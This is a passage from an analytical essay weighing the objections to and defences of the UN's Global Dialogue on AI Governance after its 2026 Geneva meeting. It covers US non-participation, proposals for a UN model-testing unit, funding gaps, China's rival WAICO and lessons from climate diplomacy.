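The Assembly can also vote. Oweke (2026), who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions the UN talks on a tax convention in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. Developing countries pursued those talks because they considered the OECD's rules on taxing multinationals unfair. The United States walked out in February 2025, and the other governments carried on. A majority could do the same on AI, and CFG asked the organisers to keep that route open.

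But a government can tax a foreign company's local business without Washington's help, and it could also set conditions for AI products sold on its territory. It could not find out what happens inside an American laboratory, so the objection is strong for frontier AI but much weaker for the AI systems that governments and hospitals buy.

### The countries and companies that build frontier AI

CSIS argues that the American rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance" because global governance means little without the country that leads in AI. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), the former UN development official Gabriel Accascina argues that the UN deals only with the "demand side" of AI, meaning its use and its effects on society, and has no staff who can examine a model before its release.

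His example is from the weeks before the Geneva meeting, when the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later it authorised the model's release to roughly a hundred American institutions. Other governments had no say in either decision, although the model affects their populations too.

The usual reply is that companies have their own reasons to take part. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the 2025 launch, although the US government skipped it. CSIS thinks they wanted to improve their reputations and find business, but neither motive would lead a company to disclose anything damaging.

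Accascina gives a better answer by proposing that a small UN unit, built from existing UN bodies, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. American and British government institutes already do this, and the developers cite the tests as proof of responsibility. The UN unit would make its agreements on behalf of the other 191 member states. His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 even though the rivalry between Washington and Moscow had seemed to rule out any such body in 1953.

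That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the American president proposed the agency in a speech to the General Assembly, while the current American government rejects the idea of an international body for AI. Most of the inspections Accascina admires also rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments concluded only in 1968. Still, a testing unit would need only the Assembly's approval, some money and one or two willing companies, so it is far more realistic than an AI version of the IAEA. The Dialogue could not create the unit but would be a good place to look for sponsors.

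### Two days a year

Kerry and colleagues argue that AI needs governance that can respond quickly as risks appear, and a yearly two-day meeting cannot do that. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident later in the month of the Geneva meeting. The next Dialogue is not until May 2027, by which time the models involved will be out of date.

The commentary *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), by the British think tank Chatham House, doubts that the Panel and the Dialogue could warn of a looming AI catastrophe and broker the cooperation needed to prevent it. The Panel has since published its brief on the incident within about two months, which shows that it can give a warning. But the Dialogue has neither the staff nor the authority to broker cooperation in an emergency.

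But not all AI governance is urgent. Governments need a common format for reporting incidents before an emergency happens, and they could spend two years on it without much harm. The same is true of risk categories and documentation rules. The objection shows that the Dialogue should leave crises to others, such as the Security Council or the new channel between Washington and Beijing. It matters less for the slow technical work that Costa Rica proposed in Geneva.

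### Another forum among many

Before the Dialogue existed, Kerry (2024) criticized the UN's plans as duplication in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*. Responding to a leaked version of the Advisory Body's report, he wanted the UN to promote access and capacity-building instead of building a "superstructure" over networks that already worked.

The UN also duplicates some of its own work. The World Summit on the Information Society forum brought ministers and others together in the same venue and week as the first Dialogue, as Global Network Initiative's *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out. A few days earlier, ITU helped launch another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has about 44 members, including heads of state and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon, according to Tanner and colleagues.

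The Advisory Body answered that no existing initiative was truly global. Oweke adds that the AI summits have produced declarations and pledges but few lasting results. Their subject also changes with the host. Bletchley and Seoul were about safety, Paris emphasised investment, New Delhi centred on the global South, and Switzerland is expected to return to safety in 2027. The Dialogue's themes come from an Assembly resolution, so a host cannot simply replace them.

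Kerry's later work with his colleagues also weakens the objection, since they welcome overlapping forums as "natural experiments". If they are right, the Dialogue is one more experiment, and its critics need to show that it does harm.

Overlapping forums probably harm small governments most, because a country with three diplomats in Geneva, unlike a company with fifty lobbyists, cannot follow every meeting on AI. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that when UNESCO, the OECD and ITU all have overlapping mandates, participants can "forum shop" for the venue that suits them. The Dialogue will make this worse unless it persuades some of the other bodies to share definitions or stop duplicating work.

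### Which dangers get attention

Critics disagree about what the Dialogue neglects. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, want it to take up catastrophic and existential risk, which they say policymakers in Asia have barely begun to discuss. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) instead wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms that people in many countries already experience.

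Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta, writing for the Global Network Initiative, object to prioritising access to AI. They criticise the UN for assuming that more AI is always desirable and that countries without it simply have a deficit to overcome. In their view, this ignores the questions of who profits from the spread of a "brittle and risky technology" and whether it helps development at all.

There is evidence for each complaint. Neither the resolution's seven themes nor the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence mention catastrophic risk, and governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first. But some of Aneja and Gupta's evidence is weak. They cite the order of the four clusters, but the programme gave the sessions on safety and human rights three hours each and the other sessions two hours each. They also describe domestic surveillance as largely missing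 from the Dialogue, but Access Now raised it in the session on human rights. A fairer complaint is that no government took up Access Now's demand.

Bąk and colleagues offer the best way out of this dispute. They argue that if a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, it becomes harder for everyone to detect and respond to problems. Training that regulator therefore serves both capacity-building and safety. They also propose a standing workstream on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and a mandate to commission independent technical assessments. The Co-Chairs could start an informal version under the theme of safe AI, but commissioning assessments would take money that the Dialogue does not have.

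### Speaking without deciding

Companies and civil society groups had plenty of chances to speak in Geneva. They helped chair the thematic sessions, and Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that campaigns for internet access and digital rights, gave a keynote address in the Dialogue of Dialogues (APC, 2026). Aneja and Gupta also credit the Co-Chairs with asking respondents how to structure the meeting, without assuming that it was needed, but complain that all this remains "an input into a process" whose terms state officials largely set. They want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the priorities.

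An article in Tech Policy Press similarly calls for a move from "performative consultations to shared decision-making". It describes projects such as the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys of public attitudes in over 70 countries as promising. It suggests that companies could help pay for such work but might also try to steer it.

Kerry and colleagues cite ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names, as a body in which stakeholders make decisions. Its board answers to "the stakeholders of the internet" and no longer to the American government. This has worked for years, but ICANN has a narrow technical job, and everyone wants web addresses to lead to the right place. In his essay on the Geneva meeting, *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis similarly says that AI has none. Kerry and colleagues accept that AI raises much broader questions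 and needs more involvement from policymakers.

The critics also tend to overlook that Google and OpenAI are as much stakeholders as a farmers' association in Kenya, and would be better prepared for any vote. This is partly why many developing countries insisted on a process led by governments. A smaller reform would help more. The Co-Chairs could publish a short explanation of which proposals they took up, which they left out and why. This would take a few weeks' work and would not require any government's permission.

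### Money

The 2025 Chatham House commentary lists funding as the first of three challenges, ahead of US-China rivalry and the lack of enforcement. It cites American cuts to the UN budget and the concern that voluntary contributions, including from technology companies, could compromise the independence of the Panel and the Dialogue. After the Geneva meeting, participants at a Global Network Initiative event again raised the "financing gap" facing the global South.

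Supporters can fairly answer that a forum costs little and was never going to pay for data centres. Kerry and colleagues expect development banks, aid programmes, philanthropies and companies to do most of the work of expanding access, while the UN draws attention to it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that countries pool their computing resources in "compute coalitions", and cites a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa.

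Neither answer changes the fact that governments which judge the Dialogue by the money and skills it provides have received nothing from it so far. The Brazilian projects would exist without the UN. If Guterres's Global Fund opens with actual funding before the high-level review, supporters can argue that the Dialogue helped by giving him an audience. If the fund remains a proposal, the lack of money and skills will be the most damaging objection to the Dialogue among the developing countries that wanted it.

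### The fear of global government

The objections so far assume that the Dialogue is too weak, but the American government objects that it could become too strong. CSIS traces this view to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that international bodies often favour "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly subject to Chinese influence.

Resolution 79/325 does not give the Dialogue power to regulate, but Washington is right that some supporters hope for more. Oweke writes that the high-level review could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or launch talks on "an international legal instrument on AI". Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. Washington therefore has some reason to see the Dialogue as a first step toward regulation.

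Each further step would need a new decision by the Assembly, though, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States could stay out at any point, as it has with other treaties. Its companies would still have to follow any rules other countries adopted for their own markets, which may be what the administration really fears.

CSIS points out that by staying at the margins, the United States also leaves a gap that China "appears ready to fill". If Chinese influence at the UN is the problem, sending a more senior delegation would probably limit it better than sending one adviser.

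### What defenders expect

Supporters mostly accept the Dialogue's weaknesses but argue that it does something the alternatives can't. Oweke defends it on grounds of legitimacy. Many developing countries have spent years trying to change tax and debt rules that they had little part in writing, and this time they want to be present from the start. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the UN made the same case on the opening day, promising developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". There were no outcomes to shape in Geneva, so the promise will have value only if the common understandings have some influence.

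A more practical argument is that the Dialogue lets countries compare their rules. The three lawyers' post on EJIL: Talk! describes it as a space in which regulatory approaches can be "compared, contested" and sometimes made interoperable. Chatham House wants "translation keys" between these approaches. A company in Nairobi that sells software in Kenya, the EU and Singapore has to prove much the same thing to each regulator. With common evaluation methods, it could submit one set of test results to all three. Large American companies can afford the repetition, so a small firm in a poorer country would gain the most.

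The regulators could do this in a technical standards body, and much of the detailed work will have to happen there. The Dialogue adds ministers from countries that rarely send anyone to those bodies. They could find out in Geneva or New York which neighbours have similar rules, then instruct their own regulators to compare the rules.

Chatham House also expects the Dialogue to strengthen the collective position of countries outside the race between the United States and China. It does not explain how, but making joint demands is one plausible way. A government that negotiates alone with a large AI supplier usually has to accept the supplier's terms. If thirty governments all ask for tests in local languages, notice of serious incidents and a warning before the service is cut off, the supplier has a reason to agree.

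So far there is no sign of such a group. The countries that would have to form it are making separate deals. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined the American supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, weeks before Geneva, and Brazil joined the Chinese-led organisation days afterwards. Research ICT Africa warns that African states will keep negotiating individually with the dominant powers unless they treat the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as a common baseline. A joint position would have to come from regional bodies first, and the Dialogue would then be a good place to present it.

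Chatham House also somewhat overstates what happened in July by describing the "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a proposal that resulted from the meeting. The phrase was the name of a session on the programme, and Digital Watch reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had used it months earlier. Governments did not adopt it as an approach.

Jamila Venturini and Marina Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, call it a "meaningful accomplishment" that delegates acknowledged market concentration and the harm that AI does along its supply chain, from mining to data processing. They immediately ask how to get from diagnosis to action, which is a fair question because governments can acknowledge a problem for decades without doing anything about it.

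### Why commitments on access are likeliest

The EJIL piece argues that access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. Both leading AI powers want to be suppliers, which supports this view, and both made a sales pitch in Geneva. According to a Reuters account in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good.

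Offers of training, models and computing time are therefore quite likely. Buyers most need a promise that the supplier will not cut them off, which is much harder to get. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance about access to American frontier models after Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, even though these countries had sided with the United States. No American administration is likely to give up export controls in a UN text, so any commitment on access will probably cover supplying AI but not cutting it off.

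### China's rival organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, could give developing countries another place to go for the same things. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with Guterres attending, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

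Chinese officials and media present it as a partner to existing forums. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, called it "complementary, not contradictory". On paper, though, it has much that the Dialogue lacks, including a treaty, a permanent seat and members who chose to join. Its members also don't have to find wording that the United States will accept.

Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at a Brookings Institution meeting of experts on 23 July were more sceptical. They called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few from Africa. They thought China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

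The point about Africa is doubtful. The Next Web counts ten African countries among WAICO's 29 founders, or 34%, while African countries make up 28% of the UN's members. The founders also include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and 12 Asian countries. The doubt about commitments is better founded, because by early August WAICO had not settled its leadership or governance.

Pax Silica is the closest American equivalent, although it deals with supply chains. It had 24 signatories after its June summit. Brookings experts were also unimpressed by it, because it had no public roadmap. In its first call for funding proposals, the programme expected to support three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, which is small for a programme meant to reorganise the world's chip trade.

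Several of the experts worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would push governments to see AI as a choice between two camps. The Dialogue has an advantage here, since more than half of the UN's members belong to neither group, even counting every EU country as part of Pax Silica because the EU signed. Countries from both camps also attend, so it is one of the few places where a WAICO member and a Pax Silica member can find out whether their rules conflict.

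One speaker at Brookings thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks. That would be useful, but neither Beijing nor Washington has agreed to follow the UN's lead. The biggest danger for the Dialogue is that WAICO starts writing its own testing methods and incident definitions while American companies spread theirs. Governments in New York would then be trying to connect two finished systems, which is much harder than agreeing on terms beforehand.

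### What climate talks can and can't tell us

The Advisory Body had in mind the precedent of the UN's work on climate change, which also began with a scientific assessment and a lot of discussion. Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. It published its first report in 1990, and that December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a treaty. Governments adopted the climate convention in May 1992, less than four years after the scientists started work. Almost every country has since joined.

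The results look different depending on which kind of effectiveness we measure:

| Standard | What the climate process achieved |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and China had no target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set their own targets. |
| Shared definitions | Governments report their emissions using common methods that scientists on the climate panel wrote. |
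| Money and skills | Rich countries promised developing ones 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 and, by the OECD's count, got there two years late. |
| A voice | Small island states, which emit almost nothing, helped to get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement. |

Even with a treaty, yearly negotiations and binding targets, the UN climate process did not stop climate change. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still more than 50% higher than in 1990. The process did best at getting countries to measure emissions in the same way and at giving a hearing to governments with little power. The Dialogue could plausibly achieve both without decision-making power, which is the most encouraging lesson for its supporters.

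But the climate talks produced a treaty only after the Assembly gave a committee the task of negotiating one. In 2025 governments replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" in the one paragraph of resolution 79/325 that asks them to agree on anything. The Dialogue will remain a place for discussion unless the Assembly decides otherwise, and the high-level review is the Assembly's first obvious chance to do so. The United States also ratified the climate convention within months of its adoption, but today it opposes far weaker arrangements for AI.

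Measurement is also easier for climate than for AI. A government doesn't need an oil company's permission to estimate its country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas burned there, but it depends on AI companies for most of the evidence about frontier AI. Common definitions of an AI incident would help regulators much less if companies could decide which incidents to reveal.

Climate and AI also differ in which countries need to take part. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a universal forum made sense from the start. Frontier AI comes mostly from a few companies in the United States and China, and an agreement between those two countries could reduce the most extreme risks without the other 191 governments. Those governments have a stronger claim to take part in discussions of how AI is sold and used in their own countries. The comparison with climate therefore supports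 the Dialogue best on the questions that Guterres and Bengio consider less urgent.
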